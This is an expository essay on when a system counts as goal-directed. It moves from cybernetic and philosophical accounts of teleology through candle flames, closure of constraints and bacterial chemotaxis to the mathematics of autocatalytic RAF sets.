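# When a System Counts as Goal-Directed: The Gradual Emergence of Goals from Self-Maintaining Chemistry

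## What it means to say that a system has a goal

At a minimum, a goal-directed system tends to reach or keep some state from many starting points and despite disturbance. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what more a system needs before it really has a goal. A bacterium swims toward food and a stone falls toward the ground, but nobody thinks the stone has the goal of reaching the ground. Both are made of molecules that obey the same physical laws, so the difference must lie in how the molecules are organized, in the history that brought them together, or in how an observer interprets what they do.

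Some networks of chemical reactions make it harder to say which systems have goals. These networks produce the molecules or enclosures that their reactions need to continue, so they maintain themselves in a way a stone does not, though they are far simpler than a cell. If goals emerged gradually, and not all at once with the first organism, these networks are a natural place to look for the early stages. They also raise the question of how long-lasting or heritable the cooperation among a network's parts must be before a goal changes what happens.

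### Why a future state cannot pull on the present

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves. For example, the salmon swims upriver in order to reach the stream where it hatched. Read literally, that sentence puts the cause after the effect, since the arrival would have to cause the swimming that came before it. Philosophers call this backward causation, and no accepted scientific explanation works that way. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a harder case, in which the home stream has dried up. The salmon still sets out, and because an arrival that never happens cannot cause anything, the swimming must be explained by something that exists while the fish swims.

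The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists four reasons the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified for distrusting talk of purposes: it seemed to imply backward causation, invoke a special life-force, compete with mechanical explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. Human action doesn't require backward causation, since the intention to fetch a glass of water exists before the walk to the kitchen, but this explanation applies only to creatures with intentions.

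Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a way to define purpose without appealing to intentions. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell got there. They proposed to study any object by how it and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring how it works inside. Behavior is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to some other object or event. Purposeful behavior is teleological if it is also guided by negative feedback, meaning that signals register the gap between the present state and the final one, and the object acts to shrink that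 gap. Positive feedback adds to the original signal instead of correcting the error.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) names the thermostat among the machines that fit this definition. If someone sets the dial to 20 degrees and the sensor registers 17, the difference closes a switch that turns on the furnace. When the air reaches 20 degrees, the switch opens and the furnace shuts off. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the gap is large enough to close the switch again. Every cause in this loop precedes its effect. The furnace is controlled by the dial setting and the current reading, not by the room's future temperature.

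"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives examples of goal-directed behavior that include a target-seeking torpedo and a cat that runs toward where the mouse will be. It excludes a clock, whose motion is orderly but does not head for a final condition, and a gun, because hitting the target is not part of how a gun works. It also describes how feedback without damping can fail. A light-seeking machine that overshoots gets a stronger correction, overshoots further the other way, and finally misses. The essay reports the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, and suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. Teleology in this narrow sense is compatible with determinism and is opposed only to behavior that lacks the feedback.

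### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

Later writers, notably the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, turned the idea into two behavioral criteria, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from a given state. It is plastic if it can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. Nagel's example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 percent. The kidneys remove more water after a drink, and the muscles release more water into the blood after heavy sweating. An experimenter can test for both criteria without assuming anything about minds, by disturbing the system to see whether it recovers and by starting it from different points to see whether it reaches the same state.

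Unfortunately, a pendulum passes this test. Pushed from any side, within reason, it comes to rest at the same point, as does a marble in a bowl. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and argues that no extra condition of the same general kind will solve it. Nagel had excluded such systems because counting them would make nearly every process goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. He also required that independent variables govern the system, so that the value of one leaves the others open. Bedau considers the possible readings of this condition and builds a counterexample for most of them. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum with its bob on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature affects it as well as gravity. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum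 with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it.

Nagel's later version came closer. He required that the system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine meets this requirement because it stops correcting its speed if you disconnect its governor, the pair of spinning arms that regulates it. But a marble in a bowl meets it too, since the marble stops returning to the bottom if you shatter the bowl. Adding more parts or less direct causal links to a pendulum makes it more complicated but does not give it a goal.

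Bedau himself argues that the marble's return serves no goal because it is not good for anything. The same marble and bowl would serve a goal if they worked as an organ of balance inside an animal, even though the physics of the marble would be unchanged. For something to be "good for" a system, Bedau requires that the system have interests of its own, regardless of what third parties want. He thinks a plant meets this requirement but the whirlpool in a draining bathtub does not, even though inflowing water sustains it. He leaves the reason for this distinction to a theory of value that he does not supply. That is a serious omission for the present subject, because self-maintaining chemistry falls somewhere between the whirlpool and the plant.

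### Four accounts of what more it takes

Defenders of the behavioral and cybernetic account hold that the right kind of regulation is enough for a system to have a goal. Anyone can test for regulation, and the same test applies to an animal, an engine and a vat of chemicals. Okasha nevertheless judges that the project has failed, because the observed behavior usually fits several possible goals, and no version of the account both excludes the marble and picks out one state as the goal. The dried-up stream is also a problem for any definition based on feedback alone, because no signal can come from a goal that does not exist. He thinks it more promising to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. A thermostat's dial setting is a crude candidate. Whether a genome represents an adult body in this sense is already controversial, and a mixture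 of small molecules looks like an even harder case.

The selected-effects account explains a thing's function by its history. It descends from a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. This doesn't require an effect to precede its cause, because the pumping of earlier hearts kept ancestors alive to leave descendants with hearts. However, Wright's formula also assigns functions to things that don't have them. Suppose a boulder rolls into a stream and slows the current, so that silt settles around it and holds it in place. The boulder is now there because it slows the water, but slowing the water is not its function.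 Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others therefore tied functions to a history of natural selection. An awkward consequence of the usual form of this account is that a chemical network that leaves no offspring has no selected effects, however well it holds together. Some newer versions, including those of Frédéric Bouchard and Justin Garson, relax this requirement by allowing differences in persistence or retention within a single lifetime to take the place of differences in reproduction.

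Even where selection has acted, a function need not be a goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change depth through the day. He wrote that experiments with artificial light show the behavior keeps the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to secure oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators or something similar. Either way, we can know why selection produced a behavior without knowing which state the behavior tracks.

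According to self-maintenance accounts, which philosophers also call organizational, a part has a function when it helps maintain an organized system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood that carries oxygen to the rest of the body and to the heart muscle itself. Function on this view does not depend on ancestry, so the parts of the first system of its kind could have functions as soon as it formed. Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have made the idea more exact as closure of constraints, a mutual dependence among the structures that channel a system's processes. Reproduction poses an obvious problem, because sperm do nothing to maintain the body that makes them. They have a function only if parent and offspring count as one continuing organization. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that this reintroduces Wright's historical formula.

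Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what such an agent rationally would. On this view, a goal is whatever one must attribute to the system for the prediction to succeed, and it makes no sense to ask whether the system really has it. Okasha stresses the stance's usefulness for suggesting hypotheses more than its predictive success, and has some sympathy with the idea that no sharp line separates real from as-if purpose. He also describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to plan the route. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Predictions based on beliefs and desires could usually be right and still mislead a biologist about the mechanism.

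The stance makes gradual emergence very easy to accept, perhaps too easy, because predictive success comes in degrees. From early childhood, people readily attribute purposes, often where there are none. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that goal-directed processes have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in human observers. A salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its way home by quite different means.

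Biologists have often tried to avoid the dispute by using the word "teleonomy". Colin Pittendrigh coined it in 1958 so that he and his colleagues could describe living things as goal-directed without invoking Aristotle's final causes. Mayr later defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to a program, by which he meant chiefly instructions in DNA. This avoids backward causation, since the program exists before the process starts, and natural selection can explain how the program arose. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is also the product of a program but has no goal. Okasha adds that a genome is not a fixed list of instructions, because cells express genes in response to conditions around them. Mayr's definition also doesn't help with chemistry older or simpler than genes, which has no genetic program.

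### The chemistry

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being changed by it; enzymes are the catalysts of living cells. In autocatalysis, a product of the reaction speeds up its own production. The simplest scheme is A + X → 2X, in which one molecule of X turns a molecule of raw material A into a second X. While A lasts, X grows at a rate proportional to the amount already present, much as a population does. A reaction network is a set of chemical species and the reactions that turn some of them into others. A whole network can be autocatalytic, as when X speeds up the production of Y and Y speeds up the production of X, though neither directly speeds up its own.

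Left alone in a sealed vessel, any mixture drifts to equilibrium, where each reaction runs forward exactly as fast as it runs backward and nothing changes overall. A far-from-equilibrium system stays away from that condition only because energy or matter keeps flowing through it. Suppose a well-stirred tank takes in a solution of A at concentration a₀, with an equal outflow that carries off whatever the tank contains. Write a and x for the concentrations of A and X inside, k for the speed of the reaction and f for the rate of flow. Then

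da/dt = f(a₀ − a) − k·a·x

dx/dt = k·a·x − f·x

The second line describes the production of X and its loss through the outflow. If k·a₀ is larger than f, production and loss balance at a = f/k and x = a₀ − f/k. For instance, if k·a₀ is four times f, the concentration of X settles at three quarters of the concentration at which A flows in.

It settles there whether it starts with a trace of X or a large excess. A state that the system returns to from all nearby states is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it make up its basin. Here the basin contains every mixture with any X. A perturbation is a change in amounts, in reaction rates or in the set of reactions. If we remove half the X, the tank recovers. If we make the flow five times faster, though, the outflow carries X away faster than the reaction can replace it, and the only attractor left is a tank without X. Replacing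 the A in the inflow with plain water has the same result.

The tank is persistent and plastic, but if we identified goals with attractors, we would have to count the marble as goal-directed too. The marble, however, would exist whether or not it rolled to the bottom, whereas X remains in the tank only because X keeps producing X. That fits Wright's formula almost word for word: X is there because of what it does, and it can do it because it is there. A self-sustaining reaction could hardly have less organization than this, though. Advocates of self-maintenance accounts will require several parts that maintain one another, and advocates of selected effects will require a history of competing variants.

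### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a system has a goal, whose goal it is, and whether the goal changes anything are separate questions. By the cybernetic definition, a thermostat has a goal, which is to keep the room at 20 degrees. But the goal belongs to the householder, who chose the temperature and wants the warmth. An intrinsic goal is one that the system's own organization fixes. Nahas traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from a maker or user, while an organism's activity is directed at its own growth and survival. He argues that extrinsic purposes presuppose intrinsic ones, because someone has to supply them, and that both cybernetics and teleonomy leave out whoever does. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, but they could only have meant that the steering happens in the torpedo and not in the person who fired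 it.

A borrowed goal can still have real effects. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 to 16 while the weather and the furnace stay the same, the room cools. A goal is causally effective in this sense when changing the organization that determines it, with the surroundings held the same, changes what happens later. The test presupposes that the system has a goal. Changing the shape of a bowl also changes where the marble comes to rest, but that doesn't make the marble goal-directed.

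The last of the three questions introduces duration and inheritance. A network might regulate itself well for a minute and then fall apart, or split into offspring that are no more like it than like any other network. A change to its organization would then matter for that minute but perhaps not afterward.

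## The two ends of the range: a candle flame and a swimming bacterium

A candle flame and a bacterium both last only while matter and energy flow through them, and both help maintain that flow. Many people would say the bacterium has goals, but almost nobody would say that of the flame. Anyone who explains how goals arise from self-maintaining processes has to account for this difference or argue that it is a mistake.

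### How a flame keeps itself going

A match melts a little wax at the top of the candle. The liquid climbs the wick by capillary action, as water climbs into a paper towel, and near the top it becomes hot enough to vaporize. The flame burns mostly this vapor, which breaks up and combines with oxygen, giving off carbon dioxide, water vapor and more heat. Some of the heat melts and vaporizes more wax, so the candle no longer needs the match. The rest warms the gas around the flame, and this gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. In orbit, where hot gas doesn't rise, candle flames are round and dim because oxygen reaches them mainly by diffusion.

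Heat plays the role here that X played in the stirred tank, since it speeds up the reaction that produces it. The burning state is also an attractor. A flame bent by a light draft straightens again, but a hard puff carries off hot vapor faster than burning can replace it, and the candle can then only settle into the cold state.

A better reason for denying the flame a goal than some of the obvious ones is that it does nothing to protect itself. When the wax runs low, it doesn't burn more slowly or move toward another supply. The candle maker, not the flame, also provided the wick that makes steady burning possible, a point that organizational accounts develop in detail. The fact that a flame uses up its own fuel is a weaker reason, because a bacterium in a sealed flask does the same. Flames can also multiply, since one candle can light another, but the new flame's properties depend on its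 fuel and not on the flame that lit it. A candle flame that lights a gas burner produces a gas flame. Selection therefore has no inherited differences to act on, and accounts based on selected effects give the flame no functions.

### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane stops the molecules of metabolism from drifting away. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea in 1974 with a computer simulation on a grid. A catalyst joined particles of raw material into links, and the links formed a closed chain around the catalyst. When a link decayed, another made inside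 the chain could fill the gap. A flame doesn't make a boundary like this, because its edge is where the vapor meets enough oxygen to burn.

Maturana and Varela at first thought that autopoiesis made teleology unnecessary. They described living systems as machines without purposes and held that observers supplied the purposes when describing them. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that living systems have intrinsic teleology. An organism must keep producing itself or stop existing, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can use it.

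Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production separates survival from death but doesn't make one living state better than another, because a system either is producing itself or is not. He added a further requirement, adaptivity, which the flame lacks. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from changes that take it further away, and acts accordingly.

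### Constraints and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, raise a different objection to autopoiesis, that it never made clear which constituents depend on one another, or how this differs from any other circular chain of events. The water cycle is also circular, since rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea feeds the clouds. To solve this, they separate the processes that run through a system from the structures that channel them.

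They call these structures constraints. Something is a constraint on a process over a given period if it affects the process and the features responsible for that effect are unchanged at the end of the period. An enzyme briefly changes shape when it binds its raw material, but returns to its original shape by the end of the reaction. Blood vessels deliver oxygen close to every cell without being used up. Over longer periods, enzymes break down and blood vessels grow, so something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and timescale.

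Constraints wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosome, the large molecular machine that builds proteins, and on the messenger RNA that carries the sequence the ribosome follows. Building the enzyme doesn't consume either of them.

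A set of constraints has closure if each member depends directly on another member and helps to produce or maintain another, and if the set cannot be divided into two that each have closure by themselves. "Directly" means that no later process contributes to the feature in question. Montévil and Mossio require directness to exclude looser partnerships, such as the one between people who hunt and people who cook.

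A much simplified cell with three constraints shows how this works:

- A ribosome builds an enzyme out of amino acids.
- The enzyme speeds up the last step in making the fatty molecules of a membrane.
- The membrane keeps the parts of new ribosomes close enough together to assemble.

If you take away the enzyme, the membrane and ribosomes break down gradually. The membrane develops holes that nothing repairs, the ribosome parts drift apart, and once the last working ribosome breaks down, the cell can't make any more enzyme. The test tube holding the cell constrains what happens inside, but it is outside the closed set because the cell doesn't make it. A pigment that the cell makes but that does nothing for the cell is also outside the set.

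The three constraints also work at different speeds. The enzyme completes a reaction in a fraction of a second, but the membrane has to last much longer. Montévil and Mossio show that closure always involves such a mix. A slower process must produce at least one constraint that works quickly, and a faster process must produce at least one that works slowly. Because a single reaction doesn't make a membrane, the faster process has to run steadily.

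Much of this draws on Kauffman's idea of a work–constraint cycle. In a cell, some of the work goes into building the structures that make the work possible. In a steam engine, the cylinder directs expanding steam against the piston, but the piston's motion doesn't build the cylinder.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno used closure to define the functions of parts in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich apply closure to the whole organization. They argue that an organization with closure is intrinsically teleological because its activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence. On this view, a cell has its most basic goal, to continue existing, without anyone assigning it.

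### Does the flame have closure?

The wick is a constraint because it guides the liquid wax and hardly changes while any one drop climbs it. But the flame slowly burns the wick away and does not make or repair it.

The cup of liquid wax at the top of a candle makes its flame a harder case. The flame melts a hollow in the candle, and the incoming air cools the rim enough to keep it solid, which forms the cup. The cup helps to feed the flame, the flame drives the air current, and the air current helps to shape the cup. The cup and the current therefore seem to be two constraints that maintain each other. The directness condition seems to exclude them, because the wax in the cup must still climb the wick, vaporize and burn before it affects the current. Without that condition, the candle would come close to closure. A flame on a gas burner is an easier case because it has no cup. Its flow pattern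 may sustain itself, but closure requires more than one constraint.

Mossio and Bich consider closure very unlikely outside biology. They acknowledge that it is controversial whether self-organizing systems sustained by a flow of energy, such as flames, have some simpler form of self-determination. So a flame's lack of closure doesn't settle whether it has something similar to a goal but more primitive.

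A cell passes much more easily. Its ribosomes build the enzymes that make its membrane, and they also build proteins that form part of new ribosomes. No one can list every constraint in even the simplest bacterium, so biologists establish closure for partial descriptions of a cell. That seems good enough here, since the known dependencies already form closed loops.

Justin Garson argues that organizational accounts nevertheless admit too much. A gas leak in a laboratory may persist because it knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it, which raises the same problem for these accounts that the boulder in the stream raised for Wright's formula. A panic disorder also sustains itself, because each attack leaves the patient more anxious and makes another more likely. Defenders can reply that the leak has no closure because it doesn't produce the pipe or the hole. The panic disorder is harder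 to exclude, since the organs involved do belong to a closed system. Defenders can appeal to Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest closed system in the available description has closure, which would include the patient but exclude the loop of panic inside the patient. I think the reply about the leak is convincing, but the rule about the largest system looks more like a convention than a discovery.

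### How *E. coli* finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimeter long, swims by using tiny motors to turn several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run lasting about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, nearly random direction. The cell can't steer toward food, but it tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so runs in a good direction last longer. Over many runs, this carries it toward the food. Movement guided by chemicals is called chemotaxis.

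Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which travels to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Without a second, slower process, a cell in a uniformly rich solution would keep running as though conditions were still improving. In this process, the enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. More methyl groups make CheA more active. Since CheA also activates CheB, fewer methyl groups are removed when CheA is less active, so they build up until CheA returns to its usual activity.

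A simple model captures the logic. Let u be the input from the attractant, m the effect of methylation, and y the strength of the signal that suppresses tumbling, with y₀ as its usual level. Then

y = u − m

dm/dt = k(y − y₀)

where k sets the speed of adaptation. Take y₀ = 1 and u = 5. The system is steady when m = 4, since y is then 5 − 4 = 1. Now let u jump to 8. Methylation has had no time to change, so y jumps to 8 − 4 = 4 and the cell keeps running. But y is now above its usual level, so m rises and brings y down again. The solution is y = 1 + 3e^(−kt), which gives the following values:

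| Time since the jump | y | m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/k | 2.10 | 5.90 |
| 2/k | 1.41 | 6.59 |
| 3/k | 1.15 | 6.85 |
| Long after | 1.00 | 7.00 |

Engineers call this integral feedback because m adds up all the past differences between y and y₀. m stops changing only when the difference is zero. A controller whose correction is instead proportional to the present difference, say m = 9(y − 1), settles at y = 1.4 when u = 5 and at y = 1.7 when u = 8. It can never remove the whole error, because without an error there would be no correction.

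In the integral model, changing k changes how fast y returns but not the value it returns to. Uri Alon and colleagues tested for this kind of robustness in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999) by altering the amounts of chemotaxis proteins in living *E. coli*. The cells' adaptation time and steady tumbling rate varied a great deal, but each time the cells still returned precisely to the tumbling rate they had before the stimulus.

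The model also explains how a cell climbs a gradient. If u rises steadily at a rate r, y settles at 1 + r/k and stays there as long as the rise continues. Swimming toward the food therefore keeps tumbling suppressed, and swimming away increases it. In effect, the cell responds to how fast conditions are changing, regardless of how good they already are.

This makes it hard to say what the bacterium's goal is. The feedback restores y = 1, the ordinary rate of tumbling, which a cell has in plain water as well as in rich broth. If the goal were the feedback's set point, the bacterium would be trying to tumble at its usual rate. Reaching food results from the receptors, motors and random turns working together, and no single variable in the model represents it.

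### Minimal agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must define its own individuality, so that an observer doesn't have to decide where it begins and ends. Its interaction with the environment must be asymmetrical, with the system as an active source of what happens between them. And it must regulate this activity by norms of its own, against which the activity can succeed or fail. They thought that even very simple protocells could meet all three.

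*E. coli* meets the individuality condition through its closure. It also meets the asymmetry condition when it swims, because its own metabolism maintains the flow of ions that drives its flagellar motors. A cell that a current carries to food does not act in this sense.

Norms are less straightforward. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't metabolize, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim toward it. The receptors respond to a molecule's shape, not its benefit to the cell. Judged by what the cell needs to maintain itself, swimming toward a useless imitation of food is a mistake, but nothing in the receptor pathway registers it as one. The pathway fits the cell's needs mainly because of past selection, which makes it harder to derive the norm from the cell's present organization alone. But *E. coli* also has a receptor called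 Aer that responds to changes in the cell's energy metabolism.

Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a more direct connection between metabolism and movement in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010). The state of the simulated cell's simple autocatalytic metabolism affected how often it tumbled, and the cell had no receptors for particular foods. The cells gathered where they could metabolize well. In *Behavioral Metabolution* (2012), the same researchers exposed simulated cells to a compound that opened up a new metabolic pathway. The cells could respond to its metabolic value without first evolving a receptor for it.

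If the cell has a goal at all, this is a very clear example of a goal that affects behavior. In the same surroundings, a cell with a different metabolism swims to a different place. The standard for success is the system's own, because the metabolism that controls the swimming also sustains itself. The model shows that a metabolism can guide behavior. Its main weakness is that the programmers supplied the cell's body and its means of swimming, so the cell's individuality is partly built in.

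An oil droplet can produce similar behavior with almost none of this organization. István Lagzi and colleagues, in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), put droplets containing a fatty acid into a maze filled with alkaline solution and placed a source of acid at one exit. The acid spread through the channels and formed a gradient. The fatty acid lowers surface tension more in alkaline solution, so the tension was uneven around each droplet, and the resulting flows pushed it toward the acid. The droplets followed the shortest path through the maze.

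The droplet does well on the tests of persistence and plasticity. It also helps propel itself, which gives it some claim to asymmetry. But its success in the maze is mostly explained by the diffusion of the acid, since the gradient already marked the shortest route. The droplet does not make its own constituents, and reaching the acid does not help keep it in existence. A wrong turn would not leave it worse off by any standard of its own. It therefore fails the norms condition, and probably the individuality condition as well.

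### Does closure explain action or only upkeep?

A bacterium that can't swim also has closure, and so does an *E. coli* mutant that lacks CheR. This mutant swims in long runs and rarely tumbles. It is poor at finding food but can grow well in stirred broth. Closure therefore can't explain why an ordinary cell ends up near aspartate.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda makes a more general version of this criticism. He argues that the organizational account identifies the physical causes that make an agent possible but doesn't explain its actions as directed at a goal. His example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left. A list of the causes of the cheetah's actual turn leaves out this pattern, which also holds for an amoeba hunting by entirely different means. The rival ecological account, which he associates with Denis Walsh,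 starts from the pattern but doesn't identify the organization that produces it. Fulda proposes to combine the two accounts, first identifying agents by what they do and then using closure to explain their physical makeup.

The droplet is a good reason to require both the pattern and closure. It would have gone to a different exit if the acid had been there, so the pattern alone would count it as goal-directed, but it doesn't meet the closure condition. The swimming mutant is the opposite case, because closure alone would count it as seeking food even though it doesn't show the pattern.

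Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a stricter standard for goal-directedness than Fulda does. They point out that if a goal were just an attractor, no system could make an error, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every organism would be death. They also think behavior has goals of its own besides maintaining the body. Habits that strengthen one another can form a network that maintains itself, much as a metabolism does, and particular goals belong to that network rather than to a single self-reinforcing habit.

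They require goal-directed behavior to begin in relation to the goal and to adjust along the way, by compensating for disturbances or trying another strategy. The agent should move on after it succeeds, and if it fails, it should either try again in a way that takes account of the failure or turn to another goal. They apply these requirements to infants of 8 to 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place, watch an adult hide it in another, and then search in the first. There is evidence that the infants notice their mistake. They look more at other people just after the failed search, and some correct themselves on later trials.

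Barandiaran and Rama developed this account for animals with nervous systems, and *E. coli* would probably not meet its requirements. Chemotaxis compensates for disturbances adequately, but the cell runs and tumbles whether or not there is food, so it's hard to say when a search begins, and it keeps running and tumbling after it reaches food. A failed search affects the cell's metabolism but doesn't lead to a new strategy in the receptor pathway. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* comes closer. Fulda cites experiments in which it responded to persistent irritation by switching among several kinds of avoidance. If these requirements are right, a system can maintain itself long before it can do much that counts as action.

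### Is closure all-or-none?

Montévil and Mossio treat closure as either present or absent, depending on whether the dependencies form a closed network. Taken literally, this counts against gradual emergence. In the three-part cell, the chain of dependencies is open while an experimenter supplies ribosomes from outside, and closure appears all at once when the membrane begins to help produce them.

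Closure gets a yes-or-no answer, but the quantities behind that answer vary by degree. Suppose ribosomes can assemble without the membrane, only more slowly. If the membrane speeds up assembly by 1 percent, it would be strange to say that the ribosomes depend on it, but if it speeds up assembly a thousandfold, they do for all practical purposes. Dependence has no obvious starting point between the two. Being a constraint is also a matter of degree, since an enzyme might survive a million reactions or only three. Montévil and Mossio allow approximations in applying their definitions, and for organisms that rely on one another they introduce a "tendency to closure" that comes in degrees. So the yes-or-no answer depends partly on where one sets the thresholds. Deacon and his colleagues have a different objection to closure, which concerns what holds the constraints together.

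Timescale sets a firmer limit. The constraints work and wear out at different rates, so closure exists only over a period of time. Montévil and Mossio say that this period must be long enough to include the slowest constraint, and that in a mammal it can be a substantial part of the animal's life. The definition doesn't require offspring or heritability. But if the membrane in the three-part cell can last an hour and the cell falls apart after ten minutes, the enzyme has never had to replace the membrane, so the membrane's dependence on the enzyme hasn't affected how long the cell lasted.

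## Autocatalytic sets: molecules that make one another

A bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecules that help make one another. The biologist Stuart Kauffman asked whether the same mutual dependence could arise by chance in a much simpler mixture. He called such a mixture an autocatalytic set and thought life began with one.

Kauffman first described the idea in 1971, in an appendix to a paper mostly about something else. He wrote that a set of molecules could reproduce collectively: "No molecule need catalyze its own formation." Hordijk (2022) recounts in *Autocatalytic Sets* that hardly anyone noticed. The Nobel laureate Manfred Eigen published almost the same idea that year, then dismissed it because he thought such networks couldn't evolve. (Later simulations suggested that such networks can pass on a little information through their autocatalytic cores.) In a full paper in 1986,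 Kauffman argued that autocatalytic sets were almost certain to form in any sufficiently varied mixture of polymers, which are chain molecules such as proteins and RNA.

### Two conditions and an algorithm

Kauffman's definition was informal. Wim Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel turned it into one that a computer can check, and they call a set that meets it a RAF, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The food consists of the molecules that the surroundings supply. Let cl(F) stand for the food plus everything that can form from it through the set's own reactions, whether or not a catalyst is present. According to Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, a set of reactions is a RAF if it meets two conditions:

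- Reflexively autocatalytic: for each reaction, cl(F) contains at least one catalyst.
- Food-generated: for each reaction, cl(F) contains all the reactants.

The same definition gives a method for finding the largest RAF in a network. The algorithm starts with all the reactions and computes cl(F). It deletes every reaction that has no catalyst in cl(F) or has a reactant outside it, then repeats both steps with the remaining reactions. When no more reactions can be deleted, those that remain form the largest RAF, which contains all the others. If none remain, the network has no RAF.

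Here is a small network with two foods, f1 and f2:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
| --- | --- |
| r1: f1 + f2 → p1 | p2 |
| r2: f1 + p1 → p2 | p1 |
| r3: f2 + p2 → p3 | q, which nothing supplies or makes |

Reaction r1 can make p1 from the food, r2 can then make p2, and r3 can make p3, so cl(F) contains f1, f2, p1, p2 and p3. It doesn't contain q, the catalyst r3 needs, so the algorithm deletes r3. In the next round, cl(F) no longer contains p3, but r1 and r2 still have their reactants and catalysts, so the algorithm stops and returns those two reactions. If the network had also included a reaction with p3 as its only catalyst, the algorithm would have deleted that reaction in this round.

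Reaction r2 needs p1, which only r1 makes, as both raw material and catalyst, and r1 needs a catalyst, p2, that only r2 makes. Hordijk and Steel call a RAF like this irreducible, because removing any one reaction leaves no RAF.

The set can start even though r1's catalyst doesn't exist until r2 has run, because a catalyst only speeds up a reaction that can happen anyway. Sooner or later f1 and f2 combine without help. Once this has happened twice, one molecule of p1 can serve as the raw material for r2 and the other as its catalyst. The resulting p2 then speeds up r1. How long this takes depends on the rate of the uncatalyzed reaction, which the definition leaves out.

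Being a RAF is also a weaker condition than having closure of constraints. The catalysts p1 and p2 each channel the production of the other, which looks very much like closure. But a set can also be a RAF if all its catalysts come from the food, and such a set maintains none of its own constraints.

### How much catalysis a set needs

To estimate how easily RAFs arise by chance, researchers use a model in which the molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to length n. Two strings can join to make a longer one, and a string can split in two. The food consists of the six strings of length one or two. Researchers assign catalysts at random, giving each molecule a probability p of catalyzing each reaction.

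In *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011) ran the RAF algorithm on many such networks. With p = 0.00001, none of them contained a RAF when n was 12 or less. At n = 13, 98.2 percent did, and from n = 14 all of them did. The change looks sudden because each extra unit of length more than doubles the number of possible reactions. On average, a molecule catalyzes about 0.8 reactions at n = 12 and about 1.8 at n = 13. At n = 20, molecules need to catalyze an average of only 1.475 reactions each for a 50 percent chance of a RAF.

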